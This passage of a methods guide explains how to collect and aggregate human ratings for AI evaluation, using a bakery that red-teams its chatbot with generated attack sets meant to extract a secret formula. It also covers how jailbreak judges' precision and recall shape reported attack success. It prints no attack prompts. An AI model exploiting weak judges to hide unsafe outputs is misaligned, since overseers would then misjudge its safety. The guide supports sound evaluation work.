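The confusion matrix also gives a simple score for each rater, usually the average chance of a correct answer across the true labels (*CROWDLAB*, 2022). P and Q score 0.79, R scores 0.78 and S scores 0.54, while guessing would score 0.50. In the next round, S's estimated rates become 0.37 for attacks and 0.62 for harmless sets, so the model starts to treat an "attack" rating from S as evidence that a set is harmless. This would help if S had misread the scale, but six sets are far too few to show that S did.

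With more data, the Dawid–Skene model can be much more accurate than voting. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated 12 raters, two of whom were wrong more often than right. With five ratings per item, majority vote recovered 87.3% of the true labels, a vote weighted by reliability recovered 88.1%, and Dawid–Skene recovered 94.4%. When mediocre raters replaced the two bad ones, Dawid–Skene's advantage over both votes shrank to 3.0–3.5 points. When raters' errors depended on the true label, its advantage over majority vote grew to about 9–11 points, because Dawid–Skene estimates a separate error rate for each label. However, simulations like these give every item one true label, as the model assumes.

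### How dissenting raters come to look unreliable

With real raters, Dawid–Skene uses only their agreement with one another. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) compares this to a "popularity contest". A rater who disagrees with most of the others isn't necessarily wrong. Suppose the bakery has 50 attacks and 50 harmless sets, and 30 of the attacks ask about ingredients. Eight of its ten raters label all 50 attacks correctly. The other two share Rater D's view that anybody may ask what is in their food, so they label those 30 harmless. All ten raters agree about the other 70 sets.

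The model's labels will follow the majority of eight. It will estimate that the two dissenters recognise only 20 of 50 attacks, which gives each a quality score of 0.70. A careless rater who gets a random 20% of the sets wrong would score 0.80, so a bakery that dismissed its lowest-scoring raters would keep the careless one and lose the two who hold a consistent view. A single baker among nine non-bakers who all misjudge the question about raising agents would be marked down in the same way, despite being right. Including some sets whose labels the bakery already knows would help protect the baker, but not D, because no answer key can settle what counts as a fair question.

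*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) tested majority vote, Dawid–Skene and three related models in simulations with 150 raters, 20% of whom belonged to a minority whose true opinion differed on some items. As the number of divisive items grew, all five methods still recovered the majority's labels but got worse at recovering the minority's. One of the related models, MACE, estimates how often each rater answers without regard to the item. Its estimates correlated at only 0.58 with the raters' true reliability.

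NUTMEG instead estimates a separate label for each group of raters, so a rater looks unreliable only if they disagree with their own group. Its reliability estimates had a correlation of 0.81. The method requires the team to know which groups matter and have enough raters from each. When the minority made up 30% of the raters, five ratings per item were enough to recover 92% of the minority's labels. When the minority made up 10%, even 15 ratings per item weren't enough to reach the same accuracy.

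NUTMEG's benefits on real data were mixed. Classifiers that Ivey and colleagues trained on its labels matched the distribution of people's politeness ratings more closely than classifiers trained on majority votes or raw ratings. For offensiveness, the choice of method made no significant difference, perhaps because the demographic groups didn't disagree in a consistent way. Separate labels for each group don't help if the disagreement depends on something other than the demographics used to define the groups.

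### Multilevel models

Dawid–Skene treats labels as unordered categories. For ordered ratings, a multilevel model can estimate how much of each rating comes from the item, how much from the rater and how much from the rater's group. Homan and colleagues fitted such models to 101,286 overall safety ratings, coded as safe, unsure or unsafe. In its basic form, the model gives each rating a hidden score:

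hidden score = item + rater + group + noise

A set of thresholds then cuts the hidden scale into the ratings that people can choose. If the noise follows a standard bell curve, then

P(rating ≤ c) = Φ(threshold for c − item − rater − group)

where Φ is the share of the bell curve below a given point. The thresholds don't have to be evenly spaced, so the step from 1 to 2 can be larger than the step from 4 to 5. For example, suppose a set scores 0.8 for deceptiveness and the threshold between ratings of 4 and 5 is 0.5. A typical rater then has a 62% chance of giving it a 5 or more. For a strict rater with a rater term of −0.6, the chance is 38%. The set's own score is 0.8 in both cases, so the model corrects for strictness without erasing differences between batches, as long as some raters or items connect the batches.

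The model estimates the item and rater terms by *partial pooling*. A team could take each item's average at face value, which gives wild results for items with two or three ratings. It could also treat all items as identical, which would be pointless. Partial pooling does something in between by moving each estimate towards the overall average, and moving it further when there are fewer ratings. In a simplified version with ordinary averages, the estimate for an item is

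overall mean + w × (item's mean − overall mean)

Here w is the reliability of the item's mean, which the Spearman–Brown formula gives.

Suppose the overall mean is 4 and a single rating has a reliability of 0.2. If two raters give a set an average of 6.5, w is 1/3 and the estimate is 4.8. With 16 raters and the same average, w is 0.8 and the estimate is 6.0. The same adjustment applies to raters, so someone who gave two harsh ratings doesn't immediately count as a harsh rater.

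Pooling can make it impossible to reject a set that has few ratings. If the bakery rejects sets with an estimate above 5 as too obvious, two ratings are never enough, because even two 7s give an estimate of exactly 5. The basic model also assumes that raters differ only in strictness. If half the raters give the allergy set a 1 and half a 7 because they disagree about ingredients, the model can put the set in the middle and treat the split as noise. Homan and colleagues partly avoided this in some of their models by letting the effect of a conversation's severity vary by rater.

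A model with only conversations and individual raters accounted for 59% of the variation in the hidden scores. Adding demographic groups and the phase of data collection raised this to only 60%. These new terms accounted for 28% by themselves, but they mostly explained differences that the model had already assigned to particular raters or conversations. They are therefore useful for learning who disagrees and why, but do little to improve the score of an item that many people have already rated.

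### Keeping the whole distribution

A team can also keep disagreement in the data by publishing each rating separately or by giving each row a *soft label*, which is the share of raters who chose each answer. For example, four "attack" votes and one "harmless" vote become 80% attack and 20% harmless. Both methods preserve minority views, but they also preserve careless answers, so whether to use them depends partly on whether the team considers disagreement information or noise.

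A distribution of answers can't settle that dispute by itself. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that anonymous yes-or-no answers aren't enough to tell three situations apart. When half the answers for an item are yes, all the raters may be answering at random, half may firmly believe yes and half no, or all may be unsure but have to choose.

Repeating items shows when a split is between raters with firm views, because those raters give the same answer again. An "unsure" option separates raters who have no opinion from those who answer inconsistently. A team that stores only percentages loses this information, as well as the record of which rater gave each answer.

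If the target is a distribution, a model's prediction needs a score other than simple accuracy. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on predicting human disagreement. Earlier editions used cross-entropy, a standard measure in machine learning, but the organisers dropped it because it behaved counterintuitively. For unordered labels, they now mainly use the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares of each label. For Likert scales, they use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predicted ratings would have to move along the scale to match the real ones.

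Suppose half the raters give a set a 1 and the other half give it a 7. One program predicts that everyone will choose 4, and another predicts half 2s and half 6s. Both have a Manhattan distance of 2, the maximum, because neither predicted any 1s or 7s. The Wasserstein distance is 3 for the program that predicted only 4s and 1 for the other, which predicted a split close to the real one.

The competition also scored predictions for individual raters. For ordered ratings, this score is the average distance between predicted and actual ratings, as a percentage of the scale's range. Suppose half the raters choose 1 and half choose 7. A program that swaps the two groups' ratings has a perfect Wasserstein distance of 0 and the worst possible individual error of 100%. Which score to use depends on whether the bakery wants to know how many moderators would report a set or which ones.

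Training on soft labels has helped in some studies and not in others. In *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), a model trained on soft labels matched the distribution of human answers more closely than one trained on majority votes, with a squared-error score of 0.155 against 0.194 (lower is better). But *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which studied posts that some raters called hateful and others only offensive, found no significant improvement on the disputed posts. A third model in that study, which learned to predict each rater separately, did worst on these posts. About 70% of all three models' predictions on them matched the majority. The third model averaged its predictions for the individual raters to produce its final answer, which may have brought the majority's view back in.

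*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) found a similar result for sexism in Arabic comments. Soft labels had more effect on which comments a model matched raters on than on how closely it matched them overall. The resulting models were only slightly better than a simple word-counting baseline at identifying comments that people disagreed on. Soft labels don't guarantee that a detector will learn the minority's view, but they are still worth publishing because another team can convert them to majority votes and can't recover them from majority votes.

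### One dataset under three rules

Even a team that publishes every rating has to decide which items to use. Suppose five people rate how likely a customer is to send each of six sets, from 1 (never) to 7 (certainly). The bakery could accept a set if most raters give it at least a 5, if its mean rating is at least 4.5, or if nobody rates it below 4.

| Set | Ratings | Mean | Most give 5 or more | Mean of 4.5 or more | Nobody below 4 |
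|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spices for a school fair | 6, 6, 7, 5, 6 | 6.0 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Ingredients and allergies | 5, 5, 6, 2, 1 | 3.8 | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Baking at home without an oven | 7, 6, 4, 4, 4 | 5.0 | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Dough texture and resting times | 7, 7, 6, 2, 1 | 4.6 | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Storage and suppliers | 4, 5, 4, 4, 4 | 4.2 | Reject | Reject | Accept |
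| Syrup at five altitudes | 1, 2, 1, 3, 2 | 1.8 | Reject | Reject | Reject |

Each of the three rules accepts three sets, but only the set about the school fair passes all three rules. A rule requiring a median of at least 5 would accept the same sets as the majority rule, because the median of five ratings is at least 5 exactly when a majority of them are.

The last two raters doubted both the allergy set and the dough set. If they answer customers' emails, the bakery should probably use the strictest rule, or at least ask them why they had doubts. If they also gave 1s and 2s to genuine enquiries, their low ratings are more likely to mean that they rate strictly in general, and a model that corrects for strictness would be fairer than the strictest rule.

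The choice of rule can also change how safe the chatbot appears. Suppose the chatbot reveals the formula in response to only the allergy and dough sets. Its breach rate is 67% if the bakery accepts sets by majority, 33% if it uses the mean, and 0% if any rater can veto a set. The bakery should therefore choose its rule before it tests the chatbot, and preferably before it sees the ratings.

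## Choosing the number of items and raters

The right number of items and raters depends on what a team wants to estimate. The bakery might want to know what share of its generated sets are valid, how realistic they are on average, or whether a new generator writes more realistic sets than the old one. Adding sets helps most with the first question, and adding raters helps most with the second. For the third, which raters judge which sets also matters.

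### Estimating a share

Suppose the bakery draws 100 sets at random from a much larger dataset, and a baker judges 90 of them valid. Another sample would have given a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval shows how different it could be, using a method that captures the true share in about 95% of samples. For shares, a good choice is the interval that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

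[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share in the sample, n is the number of items, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The resulting interval is about 83% to 94%. If 900 of 1,000 sets were valid, the interval would be 88% to 92%. Rating ten times as many items makes the interval about a third as wide, because its width is roughly proportional to 1/√n.

The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), fails when every item passes. It gives an interval of 100% to 100%, which leaves no room for invalid items anywhere in the dataset. But if 3% of the dataset were invalid, a random sample of 100 would still contain no invalid items about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). A sample of 100 with no invalid items is therefore still consistent with a failure rate of about 3%. (Wilson's interval, which is two-sided, puts the limit at 3.7%.) Ruling out a rate of 1% requires a sample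 of about 300 with no invalid items.

In *Membrane*, no rater saw real harm in 97 of the 100 sampled requests, which is compatible with a true share of about 92% to 99%. The actual range is slightly narrower because the sample included nearly a third of all 320 requests.

Wilson's formula assumes that the items are independent. Suppose the bakery's 100 sets came from 20 versions of the generator's instructions, five from each. Sets from the same version tend to succeed or fail together, with a correlation of 0.5. Survey statisticians account for this by dividing the sample size by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items in each cluster and ρ is their correlation. Here the design effect is 3, so the 100 sets give about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 75% to 96%. Taking one set from each of 100 versions would avoid this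 loss of precision.

None of these intervals allows for the baker's own errors. If the baker is too strict, judging 1,000 sets only gives a more precise estimate of what a strict baker accepts. This matters even more for a subjective question such as realism, because raters differ so much on it.

### Estimating a mean

To estimate average realism, the bakery can split each rating into parts, as a multilevel model does:

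rating = overall mean + item + rater + rest

The rest covers everything besides the set's realism and the person's leniency, including a person's particular view of one set and careless slips.

Suppose the design is *crossed*, which means that every rater rates every item. The bakery averages all N × K ratings. Each item term appears in K of them, so the average contains only N independent item terms, and their mean has a variance of V(items)/N. Each rater term appears in N ratings, so the average contains only K independent rater terms. The rest is new each time, so it averages out over all N × K ratings. Adding the three parts gives the variance of the mean:

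V(mean) = V(items)/N + V(raters)/K + V(rest)/NK

Suppose the variances are 0.5 for items, 1.0 for raters and 1.5 for everything else. With 100 items and five raters, the variance of the mean is 0.005 + 0.2 + 0.003 = 0.208, so the standard error, its square root, is 0.46. With 1,000 items, the standard error is still 0.45. The 4,500 extra ratings reduce it by only about 0.01 because the leniency of the same five raters contributes 0.2 to the variance in both cases.

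A standard error of 0.46 is large on a seven-point scale. The usual multiplier of 1.96 is also too small here, because five raters give only a rough idea of how much raters vary. A multiplier of about 2.8 is more suitable, so a mean of 4.2 would have an interval from about 2.9 to 5.5. Wrongly treating the 500 ratings as independent would give a standard error of 0.08 and an interval of about 4.0 to 4.4.

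The same number of ratings can be far more informative if they come from more people:

| Design | Ratings | Part from items | Part from raters | Part from the rest | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 sets, the same 5 people | 500 | 0.005 | 0.200 | 0.003 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 sets, the same 5 people | 5,000 | 0.0005 | 0.200 | 0.0003 | 0.45 |
| 100 sets, the same 25 people | 2,500 | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.0006 | 0.21 |
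| 100 sets, 100 people rating 5 sets each | 500 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.13 |
| 100 sets, 500 people rating 1 set each | 500 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 500 sets, 500 people rating 1 set each | 500 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.08 |

The last two designs are *nested*, meaning each set has its own raters. Petrova and Burden's realism study resembles the fourth design, so its overall averages are much steadier than you might expect from five ratings per scenario.

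In a nested design, each of the 500 people has to read the instructions and do the practice items to give just one rating. Individual sets are also harder to compare, because some get stricter raters than others. A sensible compromise is to recruit dozens of people and give each of them 10 to 40 overlapping sets.

Averaging doesn't remove errors that raters share, such as those from misleading instructions. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) gives a formula for panels of AI judges that applies equally to people. If v is the variance of one rater's errors and c is the part of v that raters have in common, the average error of K raters has variance c + (v − c)/K, which never falls below c however many raters the team adds.

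### Comparing two generators

A comparison can be precise even if both means are uncertain. Suppose the same five people rate 100 sets from each generator. A lenient rater might add a point to both averages, but that point disappears when the bakery subtracts one average from the other. The variance of the difference is then

2V(items)/N + 2V(rest)/NK

With the same variances as before, the standard error is 0.13. If five raters rated the old generator's sets and five others rated the new generator's, it would be 0.64.

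Leniency towards only one generator doesn't cancel. For example, if a generator writes many questions about ingredients, Raters A and D will treat it differently. Suppose raters' particular attitudes to one generator account for 0.3 of the remaining variance of 1.5. This adds 2 × 0.3/5 = 0.12 to the variance of the comparison, and the standard error rises from 0.13 to 0.37. With 1,000 sets per generator it would still be 0.35, but with 50 raters and the original 100 sets it would fall to 0.15.

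Comparing two sets can also fail to cancel out a rater's general strictness when ratings are near the end of the scale. Rater A rated the raising-agents set two points more deceptive than the opening-hours set, but Rater B gave both a 1.

Chance differences between the sets each generator wrote don't cancel either, and He and Lee's simulations showed how many false alarms they can cause. The bakery can reduce the problem by giving both generators the same list of topics, so that differences between topics largely cancel. Having the same person rate both sets on a topic also helps. In simulated studies by Riley and colleagues, applying this rule to translations made rankings of English–German systems about twice as likely to hold up when the study was repeated.

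### Simulations that favour more raters

A team with a fixed number of ratings has to choose between rating many items a few times each and rating fewer items many times each. Several studies have explored this choice with a simulator introduced in *Follow the leader(board) with confidence* (Wein, Homan and colleagues, 2023). Simulation is necessary because hardly any real dataset has enough ratings per item to try all the combinations.

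Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, used it to ask when a test can tell a good AI model from a slightly worse one. They worked with seven datasets, mostly of offensive or hateful text:

1. They fitted a statistical model to each dataset, describing how the average rating and the spread of ratings vary from item to item.
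2. From this model they generated N items with K human ratings each.
3. They generated K answers per item from two imaginary AI models. Model A's answers came from the same distribution as the human ratings, so A was as good as possible. Model B's average on each item was off by a random amount of up to ε in either direction.
4. They measured which model's answers were closer to the human ratings, and by how much.
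5. They repeated this with A's and B's items mixed together, so that neither was better, and counted how often the gap was at least as large, which gave the p-value.

Mean absolute error is the average distance between a model's mean answer and the human mean. With this metric and ε at 0.1, the smallest tested budget that brought the average p-value below 0.05 ranged from 2,000 to 100,000 ratings, depending on the dataset. At that budget, the p-value was lowest with 100 ratings per item for six datasets and with ten for the seventh. Doubling ε to 0.2 cut the required budget by a factor of 4 to 20. Homan and colleagues conclude that five to ten ratings per item are often too few, and that mean absolute error needs at least 25 even with 1,000 items.

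These numbers are high because model B's errors are randomly too high or too low, so they cancel out over the whole dataset and can be detected only by measuring each item precisely. Suppose ratings of the same item have a standard deviation of 1.5 and model B is off by half a point. With five answers per item, model A's average is typically 0.95 points from the human average by chance alone, and model B's is 1.07 points away. With 100 answers per item, the distances are 0.21 and 0.54, a large enough difference to show that B is worse.

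The bakery, by contrast, is comparing two generators. If the new generator's sets are half a point more realistic on average, that difference doesn't cancel out across the dataset, so one rating per set can reveal it if there are enough sets and raters. The simulations therefore don't show that the bakery needs 25 or 100 ratings per set for this comparison. K was also the number of answers from the AI models, not only from people, so the results don't isolate the benefit of recruiting more people.

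The best balance between items and ratings per item also depended on the measure. One measure Homan and colleagues tried counts the items on which model A came closer than model B to the human average. Extra ratings help this measure less, because a small change in an item's average often doesn't change which model is closer. With ε at 0.2, it needed fewer ratings per item than mean absolute error on five datasets and the same number on the other two.

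### Why the measure decides the balance

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to unordered labels. The AI conference AAAI published the final version in March 2026. For each simulated item, the researchers sampled the share of people who would choose each label. Model A used those shares, and model B used a blend of them and random ones. The researchers tested total budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 ratings per item (K).

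The table shows their results when random shares made up 30% of the blend. "Majority label" means the test compared only the most common answers, and "all answers" means it compared the full shares, using the Manhattan distance.

| Dataset | Majority label: smallest budget | Best K | All answers: smallest budget | Best K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES (chatbot safety) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
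| D3code (offensive text) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, first question | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, third question | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For the majority label, one or two ratings per item were best on four of the five datasets, because collecting more answers can hide a model's faults. Suppose 80% of people call a set an attack. Model A labels it an attack 80% of the time and model B 71%. With one answer each, A matches a randomly chosen person 68% of the time and B about 63%. With 101 answers each, the majority is almost certain to be "attack" for the people and both models, so A and B look equally good.

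Comparing all the answers, rather than only the majority vote, takes more raters per item, because a difference between 80% and 71% becomes clear only with many answers. For this measure, 1,000 total ratings or fewer were enough on every dataset, and the best number of raters per item (K) was always far above 10. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, their summary for Google, Korn and Welty (2026) therefore say that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few. They recommend more items for teams interested in the majority vote and more raters for teams interested in the range of opinion.

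The numbers for all answers need some caution, because dividing each budget by its best K gives only one to eight items. This is enough in the simulation, where every item comes from the same simple distribution. A real dataset has different topics, styles and kinds of fault, so eight items are too few to decide whether to accept or reject it. The table also gives the K with the lowest p-value, and a smaller K might have worked.

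The preferred K also changed when Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the lowest p-value. For all answers, the interval was narrowest with only one to eight ratings per item. But a narrow interval isn't always useful. For the third question about jobs, the narrowest interval was 0.020 wide, with one rating per item, and the models then differed by only 0.003.

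### Keeping track of who gave each rating

Both studies assumed that ratings of different items are independent, as if each came from a new person. But the same people usually rate many items, and a strict person is strict on all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested how much this matters.

They used the bootstrap, which imitates repeating a study by drawing new samples, with replacement, from the data already collected. A *multi-level* bootstrap draws both items and ratings. They compared three versions:

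- In the crossed version, they drew items and then one group of raters, and used those people's ratings of every item. If the draw included a strict person twice, it affected all the items.
- In the within-item version, they drew raters separately for each item, so strict and lenient people largely balanced out over the dataset.
- In the batch version, they drew batches of items, then items within each batch, then raters from the people who had rated that batch.

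The rater part of the variance shrinks as N × K grows in the within-item version, as if every rating came from a different person. In the crossed version, it shrinks only as K grows, like in the formula for the bakery's mean.

As before, the researchers compared a model that matched people's ratings with one that made random errors, this time in 30% of its answers. On DICES, where every rater judged every conversation, the p-value for majority-label accuracy with 5,000 ratings was 0.019 in the within-item version and 0.045 in the crossed version. For mean absolute error with 1,000 ratings, the p-value rose from 0.020 in the within-item version to 0.032 in the crossed version, and the best K rose from 40 to 100.

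The effect was larger for the toxic comments, where the same raters had judged batches of 20. Accuracy required 500 ratings in the within-item version and 2,500 in the batch version. The number required also rose fivefold for several other measures, but only doubled for mean absolute error. The researchers tested only certain numbers of ratings, including 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500, so the true increase for accuracy could be between about twofold and tenfold.

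The problem was worse when the models differed less. When only 20% of the second model's answers were random, the difference in accuracy on DICES was significant with 25,000 ratings in the within-item version, but it was not significant even with 50,000 in the crossed version.

These results confirm that ignoring raters' identities makes a study look more conclusive than it is. They are less useful for choosing an exact K, because the toxicity dataset has only five ratings per comment and a simulated K of 20 just reuses them. When the researchers cut DICES to five raters, its p-values behaved much like those for the toxicity dataset, so the small number of raters may explain part of the difference between the datasets.

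The simulations also seem to draw the two models' raters separately. If the same people judged both models, a team would need fewer of the extra ratings, because the raters' general strictness would cancel in the comparison. A team can check this on its own data only if it knows who gave each rating, which many public datasets don't record.

### The case for more items

Other researchers have concluded that a team should usually label more items instead of labelling the same ones again. In the oldest of these studies, from 2014, Christopher Lin, Mausam and Daniel Weld compared the two strategies for training data. Homan and colleagues summarise that study's advice as collecting more items with one label each. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, describe the same work more cautiously, as showing that the benefit of relabelling depends on the subject and on the settings of the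 learning algorithm. They also cite a 2008 study in which repeated labels helped some decision-tree programs when the labels were very unreliable, and a 2021 study in which more examples were better for training modern language models. Labelling more examples is therefore a reasonable first choice for the bakery's detector, though not always the best one.

Riley and colleagues compared two study designs for ranking machine translation systems. In one, a single person rated each text, and in the other, two people rated each text but there were half as many texts. The rankings were consistently more stable with one rater per text. The data had only three ratings per item, so the researchers couldn't test larger numbers, and they warn that the result may not apply to raters less experienced than their professional translators.

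Suppose the bakery has two detectors, each a classifier that answers yes or no, and can pay for a fixed number of labels to find out which is better. It can collect one label for each set, or several labels for each of fewer sets and use the majority. Dorner and Hardt proved that if the budget is large enough, one label per set gives the best chance of choosing the better detector. Their theorem assumes that every set has a correct label, that each rater is more likely than not to give it, and that raters are independent. They also calculated the exact chances for nearly five billion combinations of smaller budgets and accuracies, and one label per set was consistently best.

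A simplified calculation shows why labelling three times as many sets once each is better than having three raters label each set. If each label is correct with probability q, the better detector's expected lead on the test is (2q − 1) times its true lead. A majority of three is correct with probability 3q² − 2q³, which increases the expected lead by a factor of 1 + 2q(1 − q), or at most 1.5. Spending the same money on three times as many sets increases the lead relative to random variation by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, because random variation shrinks with the square root of the number of sets.

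For example, suppose the detectors are right 85% and 80% of the time, raters are right 80% of the time, and all their errors are independent. By Dorner and Hardt's formula, the bakery has about a 98% chance of choosing the better detector if it collects one label for each of 1,500 sets, and about a 95% chance if it collects three labels for each of 500 sets.

However, single labels give a poor estimate of each detector's accuracy. If raters are right 80% of the time, a detector that is right 90% of the time will agree with only 74% of the labels. If each label is the majority vote of three raters, the detector will agree with about 82%. The bakery can use single labels to choose a detector but shouldn't publish the resulting accuracy.

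The theorem can also fail if label errors favour the worse detector, if majority voting improves the labels in a way that favours the better one, or if new items are expensive. A generator can write another thousand items cheaply, but long transcripts of AI agents can cost a lot to produce. The theorem also assumes that raters are usually right. Most non-bakers might misjudge the question about raising agents, and a set with many such questions could make the worse detector look better.

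The two groups of studies therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. *Forest vs Tree* also found that one or two ratings per item were usually best for the majority label. The results that favour many raters mostly concern the range of opinion or the exact score of each item.

| What the bakery wants to know | Where extra ratings help most | When this changes |
|---|---|---|
| What share of sets breaks a clear rule | More sets, with one careful check each | If raters often make mistakes |
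| How realistic the sets are on average | More people, then more sets | If raters hardly differ in leniency |
| Which generator is more realistic | More sets, with the same people rating both generators | If people differ in their attitude to one generator, in which case more people help |
| Which individual sets to remove | More ratings of each set | If most sets are clearly good or bad |
| How many people would be suspicious of a set | Many ratings of each set, often dozens | If nearly everybody agrees |

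### From a pilot to a final plan

All these calculations need variances that a team doesn't know before it collects ratings, so it should first run a small pilot. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026), in *PainterBench*, show how to do this for the number of raters. They needed creativity ratings for 3,000 drawings, most of them by AI models, and wanted each drawing's average rating to have a reliability of at least 0.75. The Spearman–Brown formula then gives

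K = 3(1 − r)/r, rounded up

where r is the reliability of a single rater. In a pilot with 30 drawings, r was 0.33 for creativity, which would require seven raters per drawing. But a pilot of this size is imprecise, so the researchers used the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, 0.21, which required 12. A second question, about whether the drawing was recognisable, required eight, so they collected 12 ratings per drawing for both questions.

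The caution was worthwhile, because seven raters would have reached a reliability of only about 0.70. In the full study, the average of 12 creativity ratings had a reliability of 0.80, which implies about 0.25 for a single rater. Even the lower bound may have been slightly optimistic, because it allowed for chance in which drawings were in the pilot but not in which people rated them.

The bakery also has to choose the number of sets. Suppose it wants to compare the realism of its two generators and would ignore a difference smaller than 0.4 points. It wants an 80% chance (the study's *power*) of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% level. The standard error of the estimated difference must then be at most 0.4/(1.96 + 0.84), or about 0.143.

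In the pilot, ten people each rate 15 sets from each of two generators, giving 300 ratings. A multilevel model splits the variance into 0.6 for differences between sets, 0.9 for differences in raters' overall leniency, 0.1 for differences in how raters judge a particular generator, and 1.4 for residual variation. Differences between sets account for 0.6 of the total variance of 3.0, so a single rating has a reliability of 0.2.

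For the main study, the bakery can afford 1,200 ratings. It considers having 30 people rate 20 sets from each generator, so that general leniency cancels. With N sets per generator, K ratings per set and R people, the variance of the difference is

2(0.6)/N + 2(0.1)/R + 2(1.4)/NK

| Sets per generator | Ratings per set | Standard error of the difference | Reliability of one set's average |
|---|---|---|---|
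| 600 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 300 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| 150 | 4 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 12 | 0.19 | 0.75 |

The first three designs are precise enough for the comparison. Only the last design gives reliable scores for individual sets, but it is too imprecise for the comparison. The second is a good choice because it is almost as precise as the first and collects two ratings of every set, so the bakery can measure agreement between raters.

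The bakery should then check what happens if the pilot was wrong, because ten people are too few to measure precisely how much attitudes to the two generators vary. If that variance is really 0.3, the standard error of the second design rises to 0.17, which is too high. With 60 people rating ten sets from each generator, it falls to 0.14 without any extra ratings. The final plan is 300 sets per generator, two ratings per set and 60 people. If the bakery expects to exclude about a tenth of its raters, it should recruit 67. Adding five genuine enquiries to each person's batch would provide a baseline and add about 300 ratings.

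This plan provides too few ratings per set to decide which individual sets to remove. Collecting twelve ratings for each of the 600 sets would take 7,200 ratings, six times the budget. Collecting extra ratings only for sets whose first two ratings leave the decision in doubt would take fewer. Detecting a difference of 0.2 points instead of 0.4 would take about four times as many sets and people.

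After collecting the ratings, the bakery should calculate its confidence interval with a method that treats both the sets and the people as samples, such as a multilevel model or a bootstrap that keeps each person's ratings together. If the interval is much wider than planned, it can use the new variance estimates to decide whether to add sets or people.

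## Using human ratings to check an automated judge

The bakery can't afford enough human ratings to judge every set, and the chatbot's answers need grading too. Many teams in this position have people label a sample, compare an *automated judge* (a language model or classifier that scores items or responses) with those labels, and then let the judge score everything. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which helped establish the practice, gave the cost of human ratings as the reason for it. As Petrova and Burden note, it found that GPT-4's judgments matched people's preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

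### What the comparison must show

The automated judge and the human raters have to answer the same question about items drawn at random from those the judge will later score. If the team rewords the judge's instructions until its answers match the human labels, the team needs fresh human labels for the final check.

The team should also count the two kinds of error separately. *Precision* is the share of the judge's "harmful" verdicts that people agree with. *Recall*, also called sensitivity, is the share of the responses people call harmful that the judge also labels harmful. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with the majority vote of three people on 596 model responses from HarmBench's validation set. The last column below is calculated from the published figures, which imply that people called about 270 of the responses (45%) harmful.

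| Judge | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Harmful share it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's own classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 90.1% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 77.2% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 62.1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 57.1% | 3% |

Qwen2.5-7B has the best precision but misses five out of six harmful responses. Qwen2.5-3B is right 57% of the time, but a program that never flagged anything would be right 55% of the time. The three general models are small, so these figures are weak evidence about the best current judges, but they show how much an attack's reported success can depend on the judge.

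Precision also depends on the share of responses that are harmful. If only 5% were harmful and the HarmBench classifier's error rates stayed the same, its precision would fall from 0.835 to about 0.24. Precision measured on a poorly defended model's responses therefore doesn't apply to a well-defended model's.

Correlation can also hide errors. Petrova and Burden had Claude Opus 4.5 score responses from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as a pass. To check its scores, they collected five human ratings of the responses in each of 50 scenarios. The raters agreed fairly well with one another (alpha 0.73), and their average scores correlated at 0.84 with the judge's. But when the scores were grouped into pass, borderline and fail, the raters and the judge agreed on only 70% of scenarios. A judge that added a point to every score would keep the same correlation but turn every 3 into a pass.

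The choice of scenarios affects both figures. Petrova and Burden picked 12 that the judge had scored 5, eight that it had scored 1 or 2, and 30 in between. The clear cases raise the correlation, and the many borderline ones probably lower the agreement on categories. Sampling by the judge's score makes sensible use of human effort, but a team has to weight each group by its share of all responses to estimate agreement over the whole benchmark.

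The raters and the judge also marked which good and bad behaviours they had seen. Petrova and Burden compared these choices using F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R). F1 was 0.69 for the good behaviours and only 0.11 for the failures. If precision and recall were equal, an F1 of 0.11 would mean that the raters had marked only about one in nine of the failures the judge named. A developer who relied on the judge's list could easily repair the wrong thing. Vague descriptions of the failures may also have lowered the score. Measuring how often the five raters chose the same failures would help to settle that.

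### When people barely agree

Matching human agreement is good evidence for a judge only if people agree closely. Suppose a yes-or-no question has a correct answer, both answers are equally common, and everyone's errors are independent:

| How often each person is right | Two people agree | A person agrees with a coin toss | A person agrees with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.5% | 50% | 95% |
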